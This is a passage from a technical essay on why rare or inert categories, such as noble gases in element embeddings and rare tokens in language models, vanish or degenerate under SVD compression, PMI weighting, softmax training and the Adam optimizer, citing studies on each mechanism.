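Antunes and colleagues do not compare results with and without induction, so its benefit is unknown even for ordinary rare elements. Induction can't help helium, neon or argon, because they have no SkipAtom vector to correct and no Pauling electronegativity to rank them by.

An experiment by Rignanese suggests a more systematic way to borrow information from other elements. The network had to compute each element's vector as a smooth function of its position in the periodic table. All elements share the function's coefficients, so examples of bromine and selenium also help to set krypton's vector. With four numbers per element, the error was 61 meV per atom, compared with 46 when the network could set each vector freely. Rignanese aimed to measure how much chemical information the table's layout contains, and did not report results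 for rare elements separately.

This kind of borrowing suits under-sampled elements better than inert ones. A rare metal usually resembles its neighbors in the table, so a smooth function will place it roughly correctly. But the noble gases come directly after the halogens, which are among the most reactive elements. A smooth function fitted almost entirely to the other columns would probably represent krypton as a slightly more extreme version of bromine.

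### Absence as evidence

It could be informative that two elements never occur together, but many methods discard this information. When a table of association scores assigns 0 to an unseen pair, the pair looks the same as one that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, which hides any tendency of the two elements to avoid each other.

Absence counts as evidence only if someone has looked. Suppose that a reactive element would form a stable compound in a fraction *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then

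P(no compound in *n* attempts) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.05, a hundred failures in a row have a probability of about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the element is not reactive in this sense. If nobody has made an attempt, an empty record has a probability of 1 and is not evidence either way. Ordinary databases list the compounds that exist and leave out the failed attempts.

Calculated energies can cover unfavorable compounds as well as stable ones. *Machine Learning Energies of 2 M Elpasolite (ABC2D6) Crystals* (2015) used a model trained on calculated energies for about 10,000 crystals to predict the formation energies of two million, including many that contain noble gases. A high formation energy means that a crystal is unfavorable compared with its separate elements. On two of the four sites in the crystal, heavy noble gases generally raised the energy more than any other elements.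 Training data made up of such energies therefore includes direct evidence that these combinations are unfavorable.

A model would not learn inertness from these crystal energies alone. Carbon is at the high end of the energy scale across the whole set because it fits badly into this type of crystal, yet it forms more compounds than almost any other element. The heavy noble gases raise the energy most, but xenon is among the more reactive of the group and helium is the least reactive. Size may explain the order, since a large atom can strain a crystal. *Feature Optimization for Atomistic Machine Learning Yields A Data-Driven Construction* (2018) describes element vectors learned from elpasolite energies that cluster by column of the periodic table, with the caveat that all of these crystals share one structure. To distinguish inertness from a bad fit, a model needs examples of an element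 failing to form compounds with many partners and in many structures.

Yang and colleagues used MatterSim to examine every pair of the 89 elements in 45 proportions, with 20,000 candidate structures per pair. For helium alone, that makes 3,960 combinations of partner and proportion. Such a search should find stable compounds for an under-sampled metal but almost none for helium. The search could supply failed combinations for training element vectors, but the researchers did not use them this way. They used the results to look for new materials.

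Another approach is to guess which combinations fail. The data for models that predict whether a compound can be made consist of a list of compounds someone has made and a much longer list of compounds whose status is unknown. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) describes two such models. SynthNN generates artificial formulas and at first treats them all as failures, then counts each one twice, once as a success and once as a failure. PU-CGNF repeatedly labels a different subset of the unknown compounds as failures, trains a classifier on each version, and combines the results.

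Both models treat a compound's absence from the data as provisional evidence that it cannot be made, so they could learn that krypton rarely forms compounds. They could learn the same about neptunium, because neither procedure accounts for how often anyone has tried to make its compounds. These predictions are also difficult to check. *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* (2025) applied the approach to a family of crystals and had records of successful synthesis for only 33 of the 225 compounds it took from the Materials Project. Nobody knows whether the rest can be made, so the only valid score is the share of known successes that the model identifies. A model could therefore score perfectly by classifying every compound as possible, and wrongly ruling out every neptunium compound would not lower its score if the test contained none that had been made.

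## What is lost when a table is compressed into few dimensions

A category whose row in a table differs from every other row can still vanish when a method such as Atom2Vec compresses the table into short vectors. Compression keeps only the strongest patterns, and a pattern's strength depends on what the cells contain.

### Splitting a table into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a table *X* as a sum of patterns:

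*X* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *s*₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* has one number per item, and each *v* has one number per context. A pattern's contribution to a cell is the item's number in *u* times the context's number in *v* times the singular value *s*. As vectors, every *u* and *v* has length 1, so *s* alone measures the pattern's strength. The *u*s are at right angles to one another, and so are the *v*s, which makes the patterns independent. The sum starts with the strongest pattern.

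Saxe and colleagues use the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The pattern that separates animals from plants has positive numbers for the canary and salmon and negative numbers for the oak and rose. It also has a positive number for the property of moving and a negative number for having roots.

The rank of a table is the number of patterns with a singular value above zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the *d* strongest patterns add up to the best approximation of rank *d*. No other table of that rank or lower has a smaller sum of squared differences from *X*, and the sum equals the squares of the omitted singular values:

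error = *s*²₍d+1₎ + *s*²₍d+2₎ + …

An item's compressed vector consists of its number in each of the *d* remaining *u*s, multiplied by the matching *s*.

The approximation minimizes the total error across the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any single row. An error of 1 adds the same amount to the total whether the cell holds 1 or 1,000, so leaving out an entire row of small numbers adds little to it.

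### Three versions of the six-item table

In the six-item table, A and B share contexts 1 and 2, C and D share contexts 3 and 4, and E and F each have a context to themselves. No context belongs to two of these groups, so each group produces exactly one pattern. If a group has *m* items and *n* contexts, and each of its cells holds the number *c*, the singular value is

*s* = *c* × √(*mn*)

For A and B this gives 10 × √4 = 20, and for C and D it gives 10. E's pattern has strength 2 and F's has strength 1.

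With two dimensions, A and B both get the vector (14.1, 0), and C and D both get (0, 7.1). E and F both get (0, 0), so they can no longer be told apart. The approximation is still excellent by the theorem's standard, because it accounts for 500 of the table's total sum of squares of 505. A third dimension would give E a nonzero vector, and a fourth would do the same for F.

In a real table, the groups overlap a little, and a rare item usually gets a very short vector instead of an exact zero. The vector's direction comes from the item's slight overlap with common items. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so this short vector counts as much as a long one.

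Some practitioners rescale the patterns after compression. Levy and Goldberg recommend multiplying each *u* by the square root of *s* instead of by *s*, and mention that leaving out *s* also works well on many tasks. Either choice gives C and D more weight relative to A and B, but doesn't help E and F because their values remain zero.

Rescaling every row to length 1 before compression, as in Atom2Vec, removes the effect of frequency but can still drop items that share no contexts with others. Each filled cell for A, B, C and D becomes 0.71, and the cells for E and F become 1. A is now no stronger than C, and E is no weaker than F. The singular values are 1.41, 1.41, 1 and 1, so keeping only two dimensions still drops E and F. A set of *m* identical rows of length 1 has a singular value of √*m*, so a pattern gains strength when more items share it. If F had occurred with context 5 instead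 of context 6, E and F would have formed a pattern as strong as the other two.

The third version uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which replaces every negative PMI score with zero:

PPMI(*w*, *c*) = max(PMI(*w*, *c*), 0)

Without this step, a pair of words that occur together less often than chance predicts would score below a pair of words that never occur together. Levy and Goldberg add that people easily think of positive associations, such as "Canada" and "snow", but struggle to think of negative ones, such as "Canada" and "desert".

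In natural logarithms, each filled cell for A and B now holds 0.45, each one for C and D holds 1.15, E's holds 3.45 and F's holds 4.14. The order of the patterns reverses:

| Cells contain | A and B | C and D | E | F | Merged at zero in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 | E and F |
| Rows of length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | E and F |
| PPMI | 0.91 | 2.29 | 3.45 | 4.14 | A, B, C and D |

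Under PPMI, compressing the table to two dimensions keeps only the items that account for 3 of the 63 counts. Levy and Goldberg also tried subtracting log *k* from each score before setting negative scores to zero, to match word2vec with *k* random words per real pair. With *k* = 5, this would set every cell for A, B, C and D to zero before compression.

The small table exaggerates the reversal because its common items have only two contexts each. If 50 common words share 200 contexts, with a PMI of only 0.5 for each pair, their pattern has a strength of 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. In a table of a billion pairs, a word that occurs once, in a context that also occurs once, has a PMI of about 20.7, which is also the strength of its pattern. So PPMI would not erase the broad patterns of a language, but accidental pairings can be as strong as its middling patterns.

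With the same data and the same number of dimensions, a category can survive or vanish depending on how the table's cells are weighted. When a sparse category is missing from the compressed vectors, the weighting may be the reason.

### Weighting by count in word2vec and GloVe

Word2vec approximates PMI scores too, but it does not treat all errors alike. An error on a pair matters roughly in proportion to

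*n* + *k* × *e*

where *n* is the number of times the pair occurred and *e* is the number expected by chance. With *k* = 1, this is 16.3 for A and context 1 but only 1.02 for F and context 6. The same error therefore costs about sixteen times as much on the common pair, and F loses most of the advantage that its high PMI gave it.

Exact factorization with unequal weights is computationally hard, so word2vec uses gradient descent to approach a solution. Levy and Goldberg measured how far each method was from the best possible value of word2vec's own objective. At *k* = 1, going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions reduced word2vec's shortfall from 31.4% to 7.4%. The shortfall for plain SVD of the PPMI table fell only from 26.1% to 24.2%, probably because SVD used many of the extra dimensions to fit cells that carry little weight in the objective.

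Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly. The approximate model factorizes a different score:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = 2 × [P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)] / [P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*)P(*j*)]

*M* is close to PMI when a pair occurs together about as often as chance predicts. For A and context 1, both are about 0.45. But *M* stays between −2 and 2, while PMI has no upper or lower limit. F's one filled cell has a PMI of 4.14 but an *M* of only 1.94, so a single coincidence can no longer dominate the table.

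Karkada and colleagues compared the scores on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using 200 dimensions. On a standard set of word analogies, word2vec got 68.0% right, SVD of *M* 66.3%, and SVD of PPMI 50.6%. SVD of plain PMI got only 8.4%, because it used most of its capacity to fit the extreme scores of pairs that rarely occur together. These results cover only common words, because the vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words and the researchers dropped every analogy that contained any other word, which left 53% of the analogies.

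Word2vec also uses methods that work against its preference for frequent pairs. It randomly skips common words during training, keeping each occurrence of a word that makes up 5% of the text with a probability of about 0.16, and every occurrence of a word that makes up less than about 0.26%. It also draws the random comparison words from a flattened frequency distribution. Karkada and colleagues' exact solution requires completely even weights, and they argue that these methods bring word2vec close enough for the solution to describe it.

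GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced, factorizes the logarithms of the counts and states its weights openly. It minimizes

Σ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) × (*w*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)²

where *w*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the vectors of item *i* and context *j*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are single numbers that adjust for how common each one is. The weight *f* is 1 for a pair that occurs at least 100 times. Below that, it is (*X*ᵢⱼ/100)^0.75, which comes to about 0.03 for a pair that occurs once and zero for a pair that never occurs.

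This weighting changes how F would vanish. Plain SVD treats empty cells as real zeros and sends F to the origin. GloVe ignores empty cells, so the data impose only one condition on F: *w* · *c* + *a* + *b* should equal log 1, or 0. A 50-dimensional vector can meet that condition in infinitely many ways, and context 6 occurs with nothing else, so its vector isn't fixed either. Training would leave F close to its random starting point. F would be undetermined instead of merged, and adding dimensions would not help.

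### Strong patterns come first

Because gradient descent learns weak patterns last, it can lose one even when the vectors have room for it, if training ends too early. The networks that Saxe and colleagues solved are deep linear networks, which pass their input through two or more tables of weights with no other operation in between. With two tables, the time needed to learn a pattern of strength *s* is

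*t* = (*τ*/*s*) × ln(*s*/*ε*)

where *ε* is the pattern's small initial strength and *τ* sets the unit of time.

Suppose such a network learns to reproduce the raw six-item table, with *ε* set to 0.01. It learns the pattern for A and B by time 0.38 and the one for C and D by 0.69, but doesn't learn E's until 2.65 or F's until 4.61. If training stops at 0.75, the first two patterns are almost perfect, while E's has reached about 9% of its final strength and F's about 4%. Stopping early therefore has nearly the same effect as keeping two dimensions, but E and F stay near their small starting values, so with a random start they would be undetermined rather than exactly merged.

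The delay occurs because the network multiplies two tables of weights. The error signal for each table is proportional to the current size of the other, so when both start small, a pattern grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. In a network with only one table, learning a pattern takes *τ* × ln(*s*/*ε*). All four patterns then take between 4.6 and 7.6 units, and F's is learned first. Embedding methods multiply an item's vector by a context's vector, so they have the same delay as the two-table network.

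Until the network learns a weak pattern, it applies stronger ones to the same items. Partway through training, the network in Saxe and colleagues' example predicts that the salmon can fly, because it has learned that the salmon is an animal and that some animals fly, but not yet how birds differ from fish. A sparse item can therefore take on the average properties of a group the network has learned well, whereas an isolated item like F would stay near the origin.

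Karkada and colleagues found the same order in word2vec-like models, which learn one pattern at a time, strongest first. Each new pattern raises the effective rank of the vectors by one until the dimensions run out. The final vectors of a small model therefore match those of a larger model partway through training, so limiting the dimensions has the same effect as stopping early. Their proof assumes very small starting values and even weights, but word2vec trained in the usual way behaved similarly.

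The strongest patterns on Wikipedia corresponded to its common topics: biography, government and geography. Broad categories have strong patterns because many words share them. Nava and Wyart proved that, in idealized family trees of concepts, a split of a higher branch is at least as strong as a split of a lower one. Karkada and colleagues found that by about the hundredth pattern, the words closest to it no longer had a recognizable theme. As they added patterns, the directions that encode relations such as verb tense first became clearer and then noisier. Compressing a table is useful because dropping weak patterns removes noise, but it can also remove a sparse category whose pattern is as weak as the noise.

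Saxe and colleagues calculated when a category is too weak to learn at all. Suppose that a category has *K*ₒ items and *K*_f typical features in a table of *N*ₒ items and *N*_f features. A typical feature occurs in the category's items with probability *p*, and every other combination of item and feature occurs with probability *q*. The category's coherence is

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] × *K*ₒ*K*_f / √(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

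If a category's coherence, *C*, is 1 or less, the network never learns the category, however long it trains, because random variation in the table hides the pattern. Saxe and colleagues call this threshold "strikingly permissive". With 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a *C* of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1.

The threshold is much harder to meet for very small categories. A single item with a single feature that it always has would need the first factor to exceed 1,265, which requires *q* to be below about 0.0008. The feature would then have to appear by chance in fewer than one of the other 999 items on average. The formula comes from a theory of large tables and is only a rough guide at this extreme. The formula also implies that several shared features can make up for a shortage of items, since only the product *K*ₒ*K*_f matters.

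Zhao and Thrampoulidis extended the result about the order of learning to next-word prediction. Their table records whether a word ever follows a context, but not how often, so a word contributes more if it follows many different contexts. If the model minimizes squared error, the time to learn a pattern is again inversely proportional to its singular value. In an experiment on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the categories of animals and plants emerged within 20 passes through the data. Narrower categories, such as things that live in water, took 40 to 200 passes.

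An image classifier trained on two classes with 100 examples each and two with 10 each recognized both common classes after 13 steps but misclassified the rare ones. After 55 steps its only errors were confusing the two rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made none. In theory, the patterns that separate the common classes are √10, or about 3.2, times as strong as the one that separates the rare classes. Multiplying the weight of each common example by 1/√10 makes all the strengths equal, and a model trained on squared error then learns every pattern at the same time.

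Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with fewer dimensions than words to keep only the strongest patterns, and a small synthetic test supported this. Their theory doesn't cover such models, which include language models, because it assumes at least as many dimensions as words. They also could not solve the case of cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally minimize, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. In their experiments with cross-entropy, the strong patterns still emerged first.

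The training algorithm can also change the order in which patterns are learned. Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, splits each update into patterns and gives them all the same strength. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), gradient descent learned the dominant patterns first, while Muon learned all of them at the same rate and did much better on the worst class early in training. In the linear tests, every algorithm eventually reached the same solution, so Muon's advantage there was temporary. According to a summary in *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), on text where a few classes are very common and most are rare, Muon also learned the rare classes better than Adam and the common ones equally well. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cautions that speeding up late patterns does not always improve performance on new data.

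### Once-seen words that survive

*Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze, 2016) tests the effect of rarity in an artificial language of three-word sentences. Half of the sentences have one of ten *a*-words, one of ten *v*-words and one of ten *b*-words, in that order. The other half have a *c*-word, a *w*-word and a *d*-word. The corpus contains 100,000 of these sentences and 20 more, each with a middle word that occurs nowhere else. Ten of these words stand between an *a*-word and a *b*-word, and ten between a *c*-word and a *d*-word.

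A linear classifier then learned from the vectors of the common words which words can stand between a *c*-word and a *d*-word. With vectors from any of five prediction methods, including both versions of word2vec, it classified all 20 once-seen words correctly. With PPMI vectors, it put all 20 in the negative class and so got half of them right, no better than chance.

A once-seen word has only two filled cells in the PPMI table, one for each neighbor. A common middle word has twenty, so the cosine between a once-seen word and a common word of the same kind is only about 0.32. Two once-seen words of the same kind have a cosine of 0 because they have different neighbors. Ten of the 60 training words were positive, so "negative" was probably the default label for a vector with so few filled cells. The prediction methods had learned from the common sentences that all the *a*-words are alike,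 so seeing a word next to one of them was as informative as seeing it next to all ten.

The experiment does not show that PMI weighting is at fault, because the PPMI vectors were uncompressed. SVD would probably have succeeded as well, since its strongest patterns group the ten *a*-words together. In the six-item table, for example, item G is as rare as E but shares its contexts with A and B. With raw counts and two dimensions, G gets the vector (1.4, 0), which points in the same direction as A's, while E gets (0, 0). Compression can therefore help represent a rare item that shares its contexts with common ones, even though it erases an equally rare item that does not.

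A common word can also lose one of its uses. In another of Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze's artificial languages, five words occurred in both kinds of sentence, and the classifier had to detect the less frequent use. With PPMI vectors, it failed on every word once that use fell to about 35% of the word's occurrences. With two of the prediction methods, one of them a version of word2vec, it was still almost always right at 25%.

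Rarity alone, then, is not enough to make a category vanish. But the artificial language is an ideal case, in which words with the same neighbors always belong to the same class. A rare item gets its position from the contexts it shares with common items, and that position is right only if the contexts mean the same thing for both. Xenon shares a fluoride context with calcium, but the context means something different for each element.

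## Rare words and tokens in language models

A rare word needs a vector before it can get a position from the contexts it shares with common words, but programs that learn word embeddings usually drop the rarest words before training. By default, the original word2vec program ignores words that occur fewer than five times, and Levy and Goldberg set their cut-off at 100. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a text followed this law exactly, down to the words that occur once, even a cut-off of five would remove 80% of its distinct words.

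A language model has to predict something at every position, so it can't skip the words that the vocabulary cut-off excluded. Older models replaced them all with one symbol for "unknown word", so the names of a village and a chemical had the same vector as a misspelling.

Most current models build words from parts using byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) describe in *From Where Words Come*. A program starts with single bytes, joins the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the result to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can then write common words as single tokens and rare words as several shorter ones. No word is excluded any more, but some tokens are rare and cause the same difficulties that rare words did.

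### How softmax moves a rare token

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector *h*, the hidden state. Every token *i* has an output vector *w*ᵢ, and its score is the dot product *w*ᵢ · *h*. Softmax then gives each token a probability, as in SkipAtom:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*w*ᵢ · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

If the token that actually comes next, the target, is *t*, the cross-entropy loss is

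*L* = −log *p*ₜ = −*w*ₜ · *h* + log Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *h*)

The gradient for token *i* is the derivative of *L* with respect to *w*ᵢ. The first term contributes −*h* if *i* is the target and nothing otherwise. The second term contributes *p*ᵢ*h* in either case. The gradient is therefore

(*p*ᵢ − 1) × *h* if *i* is the target, and *p*ᵢ × *h* if it is not.

Gradient descent moves the target token's vector toward the hidden state. It also moves every other token's vector away from the hidden state, by an amount proportional to that token's probability.

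At the start of training, all *V* tokens in the vocabulary have a probability of about 1/*V*. If token *i* makes up a fraction *q*ᵢ of the text and the learning rate is *η*, the average change per prediction is

*η* × (*q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ − *m*/*V*)

where *m*ᵢ is the average hidden state just before token *i*, and *m* is the average of all hidden states. With 50,000 tokens, 1/*V* is 0.00002. For a token that makes up one ten-millionth of the text, the coefficient of *m* is 200 times that of *m*ᵢ. Nearly all of this token's early movement is away from the average hidden state. The term *m*/*V* is the same for every token, so all the rare tokens move in nearly the same direction and gather in one region. The same gradient can merge the rare classes of an image classifier.

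The downward push on a token's score weakens as the token's predicted probability falls. Under plain gradient descent, the downward and upward pushes balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency. A token that never occurs gets no upward push, so its score keeps falling, more and more slowly.

A token's input vector, which the model looks up when it reads text, gets a gradient only when the token appears in that text, as with krypton's vector in SkipAtom. When the token is absent, the vector changes only through weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused vector by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its length remains, so the vectors of unused tokens end up close to zero and to one another. Without weight decay, an unused vector stays at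 its random starting value, which the training data do not determine.

Some models save memory by using the same vector to represent a token in the input and to predict it in the output, which is called weight tying. In those models, training updates from the output layer also change the input vectors.

### Rare words with unrelated neighbors

Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, looked at the neighbors of rare words in two sets of vectors, one from word2vec trained on Google News and the other from a transformer trained to translate between English and German. They called the most frequent 20% of words popular and the rest rare. Rare words, unlike popular ones, usually had neighbors unrelated to them in meaning. In the word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbors of "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away.

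More than 90% of the neighbors of rare words were themselves rare, but about 80% would be expected by chance, because 80% of the vocabulary counts as rare. A two-dimensional map of each set is better evidence, since rare and popular words occupy different regions in it.

Gong and colleagues say rare and popular words separate because training seldom updates the vectors of rare words. All the vectors started near the origin, and those of popular words moved about twice as far on average as those of rare words. This is expected of input vectors, and it means the positions of rare words are partly undetermined.

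Their remedy is to train a second network to predict from a word's vector whether the word is rare. The embeddings are trained both to perform well on their main task and to make the second network predict wrongly. This improved on the baseline in word similarity, language modeling, translation and text classification. But hiding a word's frequency adds no information about its meaning. The vector for "Peking" could move among those of popular words and still be far from the vector for "Beijing", unless training on the main task moved it closer.

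### The narrow cone

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied output word vectors in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer that used the same word vectors for input and output on English–German translation, and found that almost every pair of words had positive cosine similarity. The vectors lay in a narrow cone pointing away from the origin. Word2vec's vectors, and the output vectors of a network that classifies handwritten digits, were spread around the origin.

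Their analysis starts with a token that never occurs. If everything else in the model is fixed, training only has to minimize the average of

log(exp(*h* · *w*) + *C*)

where *w* is the token's vector and *C*, which differs from one hidden state to the next, is the contribution of all the other tokens. This quantity falls whenever *h* · *w* falls. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as *w* grows longer in that direction, which is the same unlimited growth that may explain krypton's SkipAtom vector. Such a direction exists exactly when the hidden states do not surround the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization, a standard step that rescales hidden states, makes this very likely in practice.

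For a token that does occur, the loss has two parts, one from sentences without the token and one from sentences with it. Almost all sentences contain neither of two rare tokens, so the first part is nearly identical for both. If that part curves steeply enough to have a single well-defined minimum, the two tokens end up close together whatever they mean.

Gao and colleagues widened the cone by adding a penalty on the average cosine between all pairs of vectors. This lowered perplexity by 2.0 points on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 50 means the model predicts the text as well as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options at each step, so lower is better. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale, rose by about one point in each translation direction. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation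 Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty isn't enough to prevent the problem under certain conditions.

### Changing only the rare tokens' gradients

A penalty on all pairs also disturbs common tokens, whose vectors may have been fine. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, asked whether rare tokens were causing the other tokens' vectors to degenerate. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, and labeled 30% of the tokens frequent, 50% medium and 20% rare. Early in training, the rare tokens' vectors moved away from the others first, and the other groups followed.

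They used an isotropy score to measure how evenly the vectors spread. For a direction *a*, let *Z*(*a*) be the sum of exp(*w*ᵢ · *a*) over all tokens, where *w*ᵢ is the vector for token *i*. The score is the smallest *Z*(*a*) divided by the largest, over a standard set of directions. It is 1 when the vectors favor no direction and close to 0 when they strongly favor one.

In a first experiment, the researchers froze the rare tokens' vectors at their starting values. The score for frequent tokens rose from 0.426 to 0.840, even though their own training had not changed. The rare tokens did worse, because their vectors could not change during training.

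| Experiment | Rare tokens' vectors | Perplexity, frequent tokens | Perplexity, rare tokens | Perplexity, all tokens | Isotropy, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Trained normally | 16.58 | 814 | 20.77 | 0.293 |
| Freezing | Frozen | 16.48 | 3,018 | 20.78 | 0.739 |
| Gating | Trained normally | 13.30 | 439 | 15.51 | 0.377 |
| Gating | Weaker push | 13.35 | 75 | 15.51 | 0.813 |

Next they divided the gradient of a rare token into three parts: the pull toward contexts in which it is the target, the push away from contexts with a common target, and the push away from contexts with another rare target. Removing only the push from contexts with other rare targets barely helped, and isotropy reached only 0.317. The push from contexts with common targets caused most of the damage. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with that push as without it.

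Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens that push. It counts how often each token appeared during the last full pass through the data and multiplies the push on a rare token by its average number of appearances per step. A token that appears once in a hundred steps keeps 1% of the push. A similar but milder rule applies between the very rare tokens and the less rare ones.

Gating cut the perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, but this may overstate how much the vectors improved. A model that simply gave every rare token more probability would also score better whenever a rare token was the target. Gating seems to have had some of this effect, since the generated text contained 345 different rare tokens, up from 91 without gating and more than the 300 in the human text. But gating also improved results on word similarity, which depends on the vectors and not on the predicted probabilities.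 Overall perplexity was 15.51 both with and without gating, so the average did not reflect the change on rare tokens, just as it did not for krypton.

### What the Adam optimizer adds

The push away from the average hidden state explains why rare tokens gather, but not why the whole vocabulary shifts away from the origin. For any one prediction, the gradients of all the output vectors sum to zero, because the target's coefficient, *p*ₜ − 1, cancels the probabilities of all the other tokens. The average output vector therefore never moves under plain gradient descent. Common tokens move toward the average hidden state as rare tokens move away from it.

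*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts how the explanation for the cone shape changed. In 2021, Biś and colleagues found that the vectors are spread almost evenly around their own center and look like a cone mainly because that center is far from the origin. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced the center's shift away from the origin to Adam, the optimizer that most language models use.

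Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running average of squared gradients, which sets its step sizes, is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, so it enlarges updates about ten times as much for a token that is 100 times rarer. The enlarged updates to rare tokens no longer cancel the updates to common ones, so the center of the embeddings drifts.

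Coupled Adam, a version of the Adam optimizer, divides the steps of all tokens by the same number, the average over the vocabulary. In a model with 760 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, it raised isotropy from 0.28 to 0.94 and the correlation between the model's word similarities and human ratings from 0.03 to 0.58. The test loss improved only from 2.68 to 2.65, and with 5 billion training tokens it did not improve.

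The gain in prediction may be small because adding the same vector *u* to every output vector changes every score by *u* · *h*, which leaves the softmax probabilities the same. Kar (2026) points out in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that the shift therefore doesn't affect predictions in a model with separate input and output vectors and no weight decay. If the input and output vectors are tied, the shift also changes the model's input. Kar proved that the Muon optimizer would also keep the center fixed, but practitioners usually use Muon only for the hidden layers and train the output layer with a form of Adam.

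A shift shared by all token vectors also makes cosines misleading. If the center of the vectors is far enough from the origin, any two tokens have a cosine near 1, even tokens that the model separates easily. Anyone testing whether rare tokens have merged should first subtract the average vector. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does this in its comparisons and reports how strongly the vectors of six recent large models point in shared directions. The effect was about 60 times as strong in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as in the model with the second-strongest effect.

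Kar also found that Adam affects individual rare tokens in a way that does change predictions. When a rare token finally appears, its large gradient inflates the running average, which shrinks the upward step. During the long gap that follows, the average decays, so the small downward steps grow. Kar solved the case of a simplified Adam, without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals. In the long run, the model's probability for the token, divided by the token's true frequency, approaches

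*κ* / [2 × (exp(*κ*/2) − 1)], with *κ* = (1 − *β*₂) / (*qB*)

where *q* is the token's frequency, *B* is the number of tokens per batch, and *β*₂ sets how long the running average remembers. The ratio is 0.77 when *κ* is 1 and 0.03 when *κ* is 10. With *β*₂ at 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, *κ* reaches 10 for a token that makes up about one in 800,000. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward steps alike.

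Kar tested this on a small language model and artificial text with known probabilities. With *β*₂ at 0.95, training with Adam typically left the rarest tokens with about 7% of their true probability. At 0.999, the bias was too small for the test to detect. Whether large models have the same bias is unknown. At 4 million tokens per batch and a *β*₂ of 0.95, *κ* exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million, so the bias is more likely in fine-tuning, which often uses small batches.

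### Tokens that the training text hardly contains

Developers often train the tokenizer on one body of text and the model on another. A string that is common in the first but nearly absent from the second gets its own token, which the model is then hardly trained on. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, which has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained and show how to find them from a model's weights.

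In models with separate input and output vectors, a short input vector suggests that a token went unused in training, since weight decay shrinks unused vectors. In models with tied vectors, one can average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and look for others that point in nearly the same direction, because softmax pushes all unused tokens the same way.

The indicators only rank tokens, so the researchers tested the top 2% with prompts that ask the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. For one model, OLMo v1.7, they knew how often each token occurred in training, and the indicators tracked those counts from the rarest tokens to the most common. When they tested OLMo's entire vocabulary, the top 2% contained more than 90% of the tokens that failed.

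| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

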